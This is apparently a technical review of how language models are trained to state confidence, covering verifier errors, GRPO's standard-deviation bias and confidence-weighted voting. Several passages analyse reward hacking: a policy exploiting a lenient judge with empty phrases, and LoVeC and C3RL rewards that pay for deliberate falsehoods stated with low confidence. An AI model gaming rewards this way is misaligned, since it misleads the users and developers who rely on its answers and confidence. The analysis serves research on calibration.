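The table starts with the checks that can establish the most about an answer.

| What marks the answer | What 70% confidence means | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer or proof checker | 70% of such answers match the reference or pass the checker | Right answers in other words; valid proofs of the wrong statement |
| Environment, such as a test suite | 70% of such attempts pass | Faults that no test covers |
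| Event that happens later | The event happens in 70% of such cases | Little, but each question gives only one outcome, often late |
| Judging model | The judge accepts 70% of such answers | Errors that convince the judge |
| Learned reward model | People would prefer 70% of such answers to an alternative, by the model's estimate | Habits that the reward model overrates |
| Agreement among the model's own samples | 70% of new samples would say the same | Errors that recur in every sample |
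| Nothing | No frequency | Every error |

This ranking doesn't show how often each check errs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, found that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Rules that compare answers err mostly by rejecting right ones. On maths, the answers they accept are almost always right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65%. Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Even Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the problem its author had in mind.

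Later events rank below test suites although nobody can dispute them, because one outcome is weak evidence about a forecast of 70%. The bottom of the table is the least safe place to train. Yang and colleagues, who also sort rewards by their external grounding, warn that feedback becomes more open to miscalibration, shared errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. (Rewards with no outside check can also collapse, as the certainty rewards did.)

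### Learning the verifier's acceptance rate

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An answer with a chance p of being true then has the following chance of acceptance:

v = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

RLCR's reward uses the verifier's mark, so its expected value is v² − (q − v)², where q is the stated confidence and v is the expected value of the mark. The reward is highest when q equals v, and p affects it only through v. The model therefore learns to state 0.82 for an answer that is true with probability 0.9, and 0.26 for one that is true with probability 0.2. More training won't correct this, since it only brings the stated confidence closer to those values. The same holds for every strictly proper scoring rule because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* notes, the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the expected value of the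 verifier's mark.

A developer who tests calibration with the same verifier won't see the problem. The verifier accepts 82% of the answers that the model gives with 82% confidence, so the expected calibration error is zero, even though 90% of those answers are correct. The proofs about safe rewards don't cover this case either, because *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* assumes that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers and that the evaluator recognizes them.

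In general, if the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the model learns a confidence of v = b + (a − b)p, where p is the true chance that the answer is right. As long as a is larger than b, answers stay in the same order, so AUROC is unaffected. A developer who knows both rates can recover the true chance as p = (v − b)/(a − b), which turns 0.82 back into 0.9.

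If a checker wrongly rejects every kind of right answer equally often, confidence trained against it still ranks answers correctly, and a single correction can fix the values. This may not be true when the error rate differs between kinds of answer. Suppose a string match accepts 98% of right answers that are numbers but only 50% of right answers that are phrases, and never accepts a wrong answer. A number with a 60% chance of being right then gets 59% confidence, and a phrase with a 90% chance gets 45%. The phrase is more likely to be right but ranks lower, and no single correction fixes both values.

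The verifier's errors also affect which answer the model gives, since the reward favors whatever the verifier is most likely to accept. Some judging models approve empty phrases, and in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against such a judge ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. That policy stated no confidence, but RLCR's Brier term would not have discouraged this behavior. An output that the judge always accepts earns the full reward of 1 at 100% confidence, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of acceptance earns 0.49 on average at 70% confidence.

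### Correct answers that fail a string match

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how grading answers by exact match, a strict string comparison, affects confidence estimates. Two language models answered questions from three sets, including HotpotQA, and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The team fitted formulas to rescale these numbers and, as a developer would, kept the ones with the best Brier score when exact match determined which answers were correct. Human judges later found 115 of the 141 test answers correct. Exact match had rejected 48 of those 115 (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers.

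The chosen formulas improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the raw confidence when answers were graded by exact match, but made it 0.103 worse when they were graded by human labels. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the formulas would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 answers and screen out only 8 more wrong ones. On a new set of questions, the harm to the Brier score was much smaller, at 0.017, and its confidence interval included zero.

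For example, one correct answer had a raw confidence of 1.00, which a formula lowered to 0.72. Measured against the human label, the squared error is 0.28² = 0.08 for the formula and 0 for the raw confidence. Exact match wrongly rejects the answer, so the errors become 0.72² = 0.52 and 1. Each false rejection favors whichever method gave the answer less confidence, and these effects add up because exact match errs in one direction.

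Feng and colleagues did not train a language model, but their error rates can be used in the formula above, along with two sets that Gupta and Joshi report for MATH-500. The last two columns are calculations that assume errors are equally likely for all answers of the same kind.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence learned at a true 90% | At a true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
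| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 90% | 0% | 81% | 18% |
| Judging model, MATH-500 | 84% | 34% | 79% | 44% |
| Exact match, open questions | 58% | 0% | 52% | 12% |

Training against exact match would make a model severely underconfident in its good answers. Using the judging model instead would make it give bad answers more than twice the confidence they deserve, which is worse for a user who relies on low confidence as a warning. RLCR's calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA measures how well its confidence agrees with a string match, and its confidence could agree considerably less well with the truth.

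Looser matching rejects fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the reference, false rejections fell from 48 to 19, but two wrong answers were accepted. Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks it against Wikipedia passages. It retrieves these using only the question, so that the answer can't influence the evidence. On new answers, its average error over right and wrong answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight older graders. However, it accepted wrong answers more often than that grader did, and the team didn't test it as a training reward.

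### How much noise training can stand

The difference a − b also governs how well a model learns to answer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J and analyzes GRPO with a verifier that errs at random. When J is positive, correct answers become more common and noise mostly slows learning. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Gupta and Joshi report that in the paper's code-generation experiments, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, so the two kinds of error do not have quite the same effect.

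Training can improve accuracy even when the rewards contain a lot of random noise. In another study from the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Noise like this would distort a model's stated confidence much more. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the model would learn to state 58% confidence in answers that are true 90% of the time and 44% in answers that are true 20% of the time. A developer who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the verifier was good enough.

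Noise that follows the model's own mistakes lowers accuracy more. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used the model's own wrong answers as reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. When half were wrong, none of five newer algorithms did better than GRPO. Training on these references rewards errors the model is already inclined to make, and a calibration reward would presumably teach it to be confident in them.

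Direct measurements of confidence under noisy labels come from supervised training. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a small classifier on labels with known shares of errors. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels changed at random, its confidence was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below its accuracy. The expected calibration error was almost the same at 10% noise (6.4 points) as with clean labels (7.0), because overconfidence turned into underconfidence of similar size. Each noisy setting was run only once. The wrong labels also affected a later rescaling step, so the training loss may not explain the whole shift.

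If the error rates are known, the trainer can correct the marks. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a substitute reward whose average equals the true one. For a mark c, it is

(c − b)/(a − b)

With the verifier from the first example, an accepted answer counts as 1.125 and a rejected one as −0.125. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. If the Brier term used this value, the best confidence to state would be the true chance p. Cai and colleagues instead used the correction to improve answers. With real verifiers, accuracy was 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than with a rule-based reward.

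The rates are usually unknown. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) estimates them from how several annotators' labels agree. It assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Models used as judges probably violate that assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

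### When the outcome itself is random

The result of a gene experiment or an election can be uncertain beforehand, but the recorded outcome is still a correct label. This uncertainty needs no correction, because a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecast of the event's true probability.

The confidence a model learns depends on how the trainer chooses the label. If 70% of doctors would call an image suspicious, a label from one randomly chosen doctor teaches the model to be 70% confident. A majority vote among many doctors would nearly always be "suspicious", which teaches the model to be close to 100% confident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that voted labels remove the disagreement that the model's confidence should reflect.

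The training algorithm can remove it too. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithmic score as the reward. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate, GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest available value, 1%, when the true rate was below 50% and to the highest, 99%, when it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real data from gene experiments, where it had to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell:

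| Algorithm | Simulation, ECE | Simulation, AUROC | Gene experiments, ECE | Gene experiments, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all three, since it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%.

The fault lies in the last step of GRPO's advantage, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose the true chance is 70%, half of the group says 70% and the other half says 80%. With the Brier score as the reward:

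| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Advantage of 80% without division | Advantage of 80% with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (7 times in 10) | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.025 | +1 |
| Doesn't happen (3 in 10) | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.075 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.005 | +0.4 |

The overconfident forecast of 80% usually scores slightly better than 70%, but occasionally scores much worse. Without division, the rare large losses outweigh the frequent small gains, so the update favors 70%. Division makes every gain and loss the same size, so the update favors 80% because it wins more often. Once the model has moved to 80%, the same comparison favors 90%.

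Bereket and Leskovec give the general form. If r₁ and r₀ are a forecast's rewards when the event does and doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ are the group's mean rewards in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations, the average advantage is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

For forecasts above 50%, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Training used only the logarithmic score, but calculations for the Brier score showed the same bias.

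The problem could also affect confidence in ordinary answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes GRPO with the division as the typical choice for training stated confidence. When all attempts at a question give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, like identical forecasts of one event. If the model can't tell such questions apart and is right on 70% of them, the division would push its confidence in all of them toward 100%. In groups that mix right and wrong answers, the attempts don't all get the same mark, so the size of the effect in methods such as RLCR is an open question.

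### Forecasts of real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The model was given news headlines from before a chosen date and produced a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. They trained it on each question only once, in chronological order, because it could have memorized the outcomes on a second pass. All 1,265 test questions had prediction dates after the last training question was resolved.

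Standard GRPO again produced extreme forecasts. It put 39.3% of them below 10% or above 90%, and many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division the share was 7.9%, but that model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. The team added penalties for such text and for missing explanations. They also used ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide. These are the results after training on about 100,000 questions, most of them machine-generated:

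| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so the model had modest skill before training. Training made it slightly better than o1, a much larger model from 2024, but the market's forecasts were still much better. The calibration figures are good. With about 126 questions per bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of 0.02 to 0.03 by chance.

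*Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports better accuracy and calibration from training on resolved events, including on questions other people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions for eight days in a row and reports that their predictions improved. Models without such training can be poorly calibrated. On 300 resolved questions from the betting site Kalshi, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured calibration errors from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

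Real events provide an objective check on forecasts, but a single outcome gives little information about a forecast's quality. A model that gives an upset a 20% chance loses reward if the upset happens, even if 20% was the best possible forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model reasoning that rationalizes what happened. The effect of chance averages out over many questions, but nothing separately checks the written reasoning behind each forecast.

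### Free text and a judging model

A biography has no reference string to match and no event to wait for. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A judging model reads the sentence along with web pages about the subject and gives it a factuality score f, also from 0 to 10. With both numbers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the core of the reward for a sentence is

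f log q + (1 − f) log(1 − q)

This is the logarithmic score with a graded mark instead of a yes or no. It is highest on average when q equals the expected f, so a confidence of 7 predicts a factuality score of 7. That confidence could mean either that the sentence has a 70% chance of being entirely true or that the model is sure it is mostly true with one wrong detail.

In GRPO training, the judge was a frozen copy of the model, since calling GPT-4o for every sentence would have cost too much. GPT-4o was the judge in the tests. On 312 sentences, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators, whose correlation with each other was 0.91. The results are for Llama-3-8B rating sentences in fixed texts. The biographies were not part of the training. LUQ is an earlier method that compares several sampled answers.

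| Method | Brier, mixed topics | ECE, mixed topics | Rank correlation | Brier, biographies | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC, supervised only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.166 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
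| LoVeC with DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The rank correlation measures how well the confidences order sentences by factuality, and LoVeC barely improves on LUQ by that measure. LoVeC is better calibrated, but part of that advantage may come from the scale of LUQ's scores, which measure agreement among samples rather than the probability that a sentence is true. A developer could rescale them. LoVeC's clearer advantage is speed, because it writes its confidences along with the text. It processed 792 test prompts about 20 times faster than LUQ. Averaging the two methods' scores raised the rank correlation by about 5 more points.

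LoVeC is well calibrated even though its GRPO divides by the standard deviation. One likely reason is that each attempt contains different sentences, each with its own mark, so a group of attempts doesn't share a single outcome.

A model could game this reward by writing deliberate falsehoods and rating them 0, as it could with any logarithmic score that doesn't also reward accuracy. The published code adds a bonus for factual sentences, but the bonus is too small to prevent this. Under the code's formula, a sentence with a 70% chance of being true, rated 7, earns 28.6 on average, while a deliberate falsehood rated 0 earns 31.6. The trained models didn't exploit this. Their answers kept their length and factual accuracy, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found no repetition or copied templates in 100 samples from each model.

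DPO training on labels from GPT-4o gave only slightly better results than training on labels from the frozen copy, which still beat LUQ. The copy has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it judges, so the retrieved pages probably supply most of the grounding. On a subject with no reliable pages, the copy would have to rely on the model's existing beliefs.

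## Using confidence when the model answers

When a user asks a trained model a question, no verifier marks the answer, so the user has to rely on a confidence estimate to decide how far to trust it. The developer can arrange for one in three ways:

- *A fixed model, read as it is.* The developer uses the model's token probabilities or asks it to rate its own answers.
- *A fixed model with an added judge.* The developer trains a classifier or a probe on answers marked right or wrong.
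- *A model trained to report confidence.* The developer uses the numbers stated by a model trained with RLCR or a similar method.

### What a system can do with confidence

Suppose a model attempts the same problem five times. Three attempts give the answer 12, with confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and two give 15, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8.

| Rule | Support for 12 | Support for 15 | Winner |
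|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Most confident answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 15 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 1.5 | 1.7 | 15 |

Weighting changes the winner, which helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Picking the most confident answer is riskier than weighting because it relies on a single attempt. If a sixth attempt gave the answer 9 with a confidence of 0.95, picking the most confident answer would select 9, while the weighted vote would still select 15.

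Confidence can also save computation. A system can stop sampling once one answer has a clear lead, or abandon a half-written solution when the model's confidence drops. It can then use the saved computation on questions where its attempts give different answers or the confidence stays low.

The last use is to pass doubtful questions to a person. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 5, a review counts as a loss of 1, and the reviewer is always right, then sending an answer with confidence q without review has an expected loss of 5(1 − q). Review is therefore better when q is below 0.8. A model that states 0.9 for answers that are right only 60% of the time would send them without review at an average loss of 2, twice the loss from a review. A fixed threshold therefore requires calibrated confidence. If people can review only the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence, the confidences just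 need to rank answers to different questions in the right order.

Voting needs something else, because it compares several answers to the same question.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a confidence-weighted vote for models without calibration training. The method builds on self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among sampled solutions. If there are two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than 10 samples would be enough.

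Their method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), first has the model rate each of its solutions. It then turns the ratings c_i into weights, adds up the weights for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total:

weight_i = e^(c_i/T) / Σ e^(c_j/T)

The temperature T determines how much the ratings matter. In the example with five attempts, the answer 12 still wins with 51% of the weight at T = 1, but the answer 15 gets 95% at T = 0.1. A very high T is effectively a majority vote, and a very low T selects the answer from the attempt with the highest rating. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on a tenth of their questions, so CISC needs some labeled answers even though it leaves the model unchanged.

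"Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs" tested nine open models on four sets of maths and reasoning questions, with four kinds of confidence rating. The best was P(True), which asks the model to rate its solution 0 or 1 and uses the probability it gives to the token 1. The last column shows how many samples CISC saved with ten samples per question, compared with a majority vote of the same accuracy.

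| Rating | ECE after rescaling | Right answer rated above wrong one, same question | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

With P(True), ten samples gave the same accuracy as 18.6 samples without it. At the same number of samples, P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms. This small gain saves many samples because each additional vote improves a majority vote so little.

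The third column shows what Taubenfeld and colleagues call *within-question discrimination*. It resembles AUROC but compares a right answer only with wrong answers to the same question. An example from their paper shows why this restriction matters. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of attempts at easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and hard questions, which it gets right 5% of the time. A signal that assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.95. But it gives all answers to the same question the same weight, so it can never change the outcome of a vote.

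The same signal would work very well for deciding which questions to pass to a person. By contrast, a signal that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated on hard questions, but with a low enough temperature it would still pick a right answer whenever the samples included one.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between calibration and usefulness for selection. The evidence shows that the two are separate properties, but not that improving one harms the other. P(True) was the most useful for voting and had the second-lowest ECE. The rating with the lowest ECE was the least useful for voting, but it had only two values, which left many answers tied.

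Some kinds of training may produce confidence that helps distinguish between questions but not between right and wrong answers to the same question. DCPO's target for stated confidence includes the share of right answers among a group of attempts at a question, which is the same for every attempt in the group. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that on code problems, models trained with RLCR and DCPO stated confidences that clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers. Its own method, CREDO, avoids such coarse values by using the relative probability of two reserved tokens as the confidence.

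Models without calibration training have some ability to judge their own solutions. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked two doctoral students to look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses without seeing the model's ratings. The students found them in 67% of the responses that the model had rated low relative to its other attempts, and in 33% of those it had rated high.

### Filtering solutions with DeepConf

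DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses a fixed model's token probabilities without asking it for a rating. The confidence at each token is

C = −(1/k) Σ log P(v)

where v runs over the k likeliest tokens. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.17. Higher values mean that the model strongly favored one token. They are not probabilities of being right, so they can rank solutions but can't tell a user how likely an answer is to be correct.

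Average confidence over a long solution can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. DeepConf also scores solutions by their least confident stretches, or by the confidence of their last 2,048 tokens, called tail confidence. It discards the lowest-scoring solutions and takes a weighted vote among the rest. The table shows accuracy on two maths contests, AIME and HMMT, with 512 solutions per problem, and its last two columns use tail confidence.

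| Model | Test | One solution | Majority vote | Weighted by average confidence | Best 90% kept | Best 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
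| | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across all 14 combinations of model and test in the paper. Keeping only the most confident 10% of solutions produced large gains but also the largest losses. On HMMT 2025, this filter raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy by 14 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 4. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to confident wrong solutions. Each contest has 30 problems, so these changes amount to about four problems and one problem, respectively. The improvement from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 also amounts to about one problem.

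Later studies found a similar pattern. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with 128 solutions per question, DeepConf's measures barely changed the majority vote unless the filter kept only 10% of the solutions. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) proposes weighting votes by how confidence changes during a solution. On average, this improved on majority voting by 5.4%, on DeepConf's average confidence by 4.8%, and on its filtered tail confidence by 1.7%. On web tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) measured 43.8% for DeepConf and 43.2% for a majority vote, and points out that DeepConf can't be used with models whose providers withhold token probabilities.

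DeepConf can also act while the model is writing:

1. The model writes 16 complete solutions, and DeepConf finds the least confident stretch of each.
2. DeepConf sets a threshold that the best 10% or 90% of these solutions would pass.
3. It cuts off any new solution as soon as its confidence over a stretch of 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold.
4. It stops sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote, or when it reaches the limit of 512 solutions.

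On AIME 2025, the stricter threshold reduced the tokens GPT-OSS-120B generated by 84.7% and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for a majority vote. The abstract mentions the 84.7% saving alongside 99.9% accuracy, but that accuracy required all 512 complete solutions. Across three models and four contests, the stricter threshold saved 44% to 85% of the tokens and changed accuracy by −0.9 to +7.8 percentage points. Some of the saving comes from the fourth step, and a majority vote could also stop early when its samples agree.

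### Adding a classifier or a probe

A developer who already has an accurate model may prefer to add a judge instead of retraining it. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several such additions to their RLVR-trained models. They trained two classifiers, each a separate 7-billion-parameter model that read the question and the solution. One used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and the other used the Brier score. They also tested a linear probe and the average probability of the answer's tokens. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

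| Source of confidence | Trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | Trained on HotpotQA: other domains | Trained on maths: maths | Trained on maths: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, cross-entropy | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.24 | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.33 |
| Classifier, Brier score | 0.65, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.33 | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.53, 0.38 | 0.65, 0.13 | 0.53, 0.30 |
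| Answer-token probability | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.26 | 0.52, 0.43 |
| RLCR | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.21 | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the better-calibrated classifier came close to RLCR. On maths, both classifiers had the same ECE as RLCR and were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE, whether training used HotpotQA or maths. RLCR also needs only one model, but its outputs on HotpotQA were more than twice as long as RLVR's.

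The averages for unfamiliar questions hide large errors on individual datasets. On SimpleQA, where the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model got 12% of the answers right, the cross-entropy classifier had an ECE of 0.64 and the Brier classifier 0.06. On grade-school maths, where the same model got 80% right, the figures were nearly reversed, at 0.07 and 0.63. The cross-entropy classifier was evidently overconfident on hard questions and the Brier classifier underconfident on easy ones, so a good ECE on a single new dataset may just mean that a classifier's usual confidence level happens to match the model's accuracy there. RLCR adjusted its confidence better, but not enough. Its ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and 0.20 on grade-school maths, where its accuracy was 86%. These figures imply that its average confidence was at most about 46% on SimpleQA and at least about 66% on grade-school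 maths.

Answer-token probabilities were also inconsistent. For the model trained on maths, their AUROC on maths questions was only 0.52, but for the model trained on HotpotQA, it was 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on grade-school maths. This may be because the maths-trained model's answers were more firmly settled before it wrote them.

Another option is to train the model for accuracy first, then for stated confidence. Damani and colleagues started from the RLVR model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence tokens. On HotpotQA, this gave an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of only 0.53. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point for more reinforcement learning, or that training for accuracy and calibration together improves both.

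The comparison with classifiers and probes covers only Qwen2.5-7B, so it doesn't establish whether training is generally better or worse than adding classifiers or probes. When Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to the newer Qwen3-8B, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23, and they report no classifier for that model.

A separate judge's scores can also be used as training data. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fits a linear probe to a reasoning model's activations at the point where its reasoning ends and its answer begins. The probe then scores the model's attempts at answering questions, and a program replaces the confidence stated in each attempt with the probe's score. Supervised training on the edited text teaches a model from the same family to state these scores itself, so the probe is no longer needed. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from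 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar factual questions and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones.

This probe was much better calibrated on new datasets than the one Damani and colleagues tested, though the models, the questions and the position of the probe all differed. It was still poor at choosing among answers: taking the attempt with the highest score worked about as well as a majority vote, and far worse than always picking a right answer when there was one. Its scores may mostly reflect how hard a question is, like the signal that gave a score of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question.

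### Voting with RLCR's confidence

Damani and colleagues also tested whether weighting votes by RLCR's stated confidence improves accuracy. They used the HotpotQA-trained model and averaged accuracy over seven datasets. The confidence-weighted vote beat both a majority vote and picking the most confident answer. It also beat two methods that used the probability of the generated text, one to weight votes and the other to pick a single answer. None of these methods needs a reward model or labels when the model answers.

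A weighted vote can differ from a majority vote only if confidence varies between attempts at the same question. RLCR's confidence varied more across 16 complete attempts at each question than across 16 analyses of one fixed answer. The success of the weighted vote suggests that correct attempts often got higher confidence, though the variation alone doesn't show this.

A system can improve the confidence estimate for a single answer by averaging several estimates. The model keeps its answer, writes several analyses of it, and states a confidence after each. If four analyses give confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.6. Using more analyses improved the Brier score, but only modestly, because the confidences were usually similar.

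### Training confidence to save computation

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, train a model's confidence and then use it to decide how many samples each question needs. Their training method, C3RL, has the model state a confidence from 1 to 10 and adds up three rewards:

- 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one;
- +β for a right answer with confidence above 5 or a wrong one with confidence of 5 or less, and −β otherwise;
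- +α for a right answer to a question that the untrained model got wrong in all of ten attempts, and −α for a wrong answer to one that it always got right.

The reward formulas seem to contradict Yang, Yuan and colleagues, who say that C3RL teaches fine-grained confidence whereas RLCR pushes a model toward the extremes. C3RL gives the same reward for a confidence of 6 as for 10, so it only rewards the model for being on the correct side of 5. RLCR's reward is highest when the model's confidence matches the true probability, and Damani and colleagues found that their HotpotQA-trained model used the whole range. A model can also exploit C3RL's reward if β is above 0.5, because a deliberate mistake with low confidence then gets a higher reward than a right answer with low confidence.

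They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can also read images, and Llama-3.2-3B on maths, science and logic. These are averages over three sets of text questions, one of them from the training domain:

| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Untrained, agreement among 10 samples | 59.2% | 0.74 | 0.146 |
| | RLCR, stated | 64.4% | 0.67 | 0.163 |
| | C3RL, stated | 64.5% | 0.70 | 0.107 |
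| Llama-3.2-3B | Untrained, agreement among 10 samples | 43.1% | 0.72 | 0.200 |
| | RLCR, stated | 46.7% | 0.71 | 0.112 |
| | C3RL, stated | 50.1% | 0.69 | 0.159 |

C3RL was better calibrated than RLCR on Qwen, but on Llama it was more accurate and worse calibrated. Agreement among an untrained model's samples separated right answers from wrong ones better than either trained model's stated confidence did, though each estimate takes ten samples.

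The second part of the method, confidence-based adaptive test-time scaling (CAS), decides when to stop sampling. It adds up the confidences behind each answer, rescaled to run from 0.1 to 1. If c₁ is the highest total and c₂ the second highest, it computes

P = ∫₀^0.5 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx / ∫₀^1 x^c₂ (1 − x)^c₁ dx

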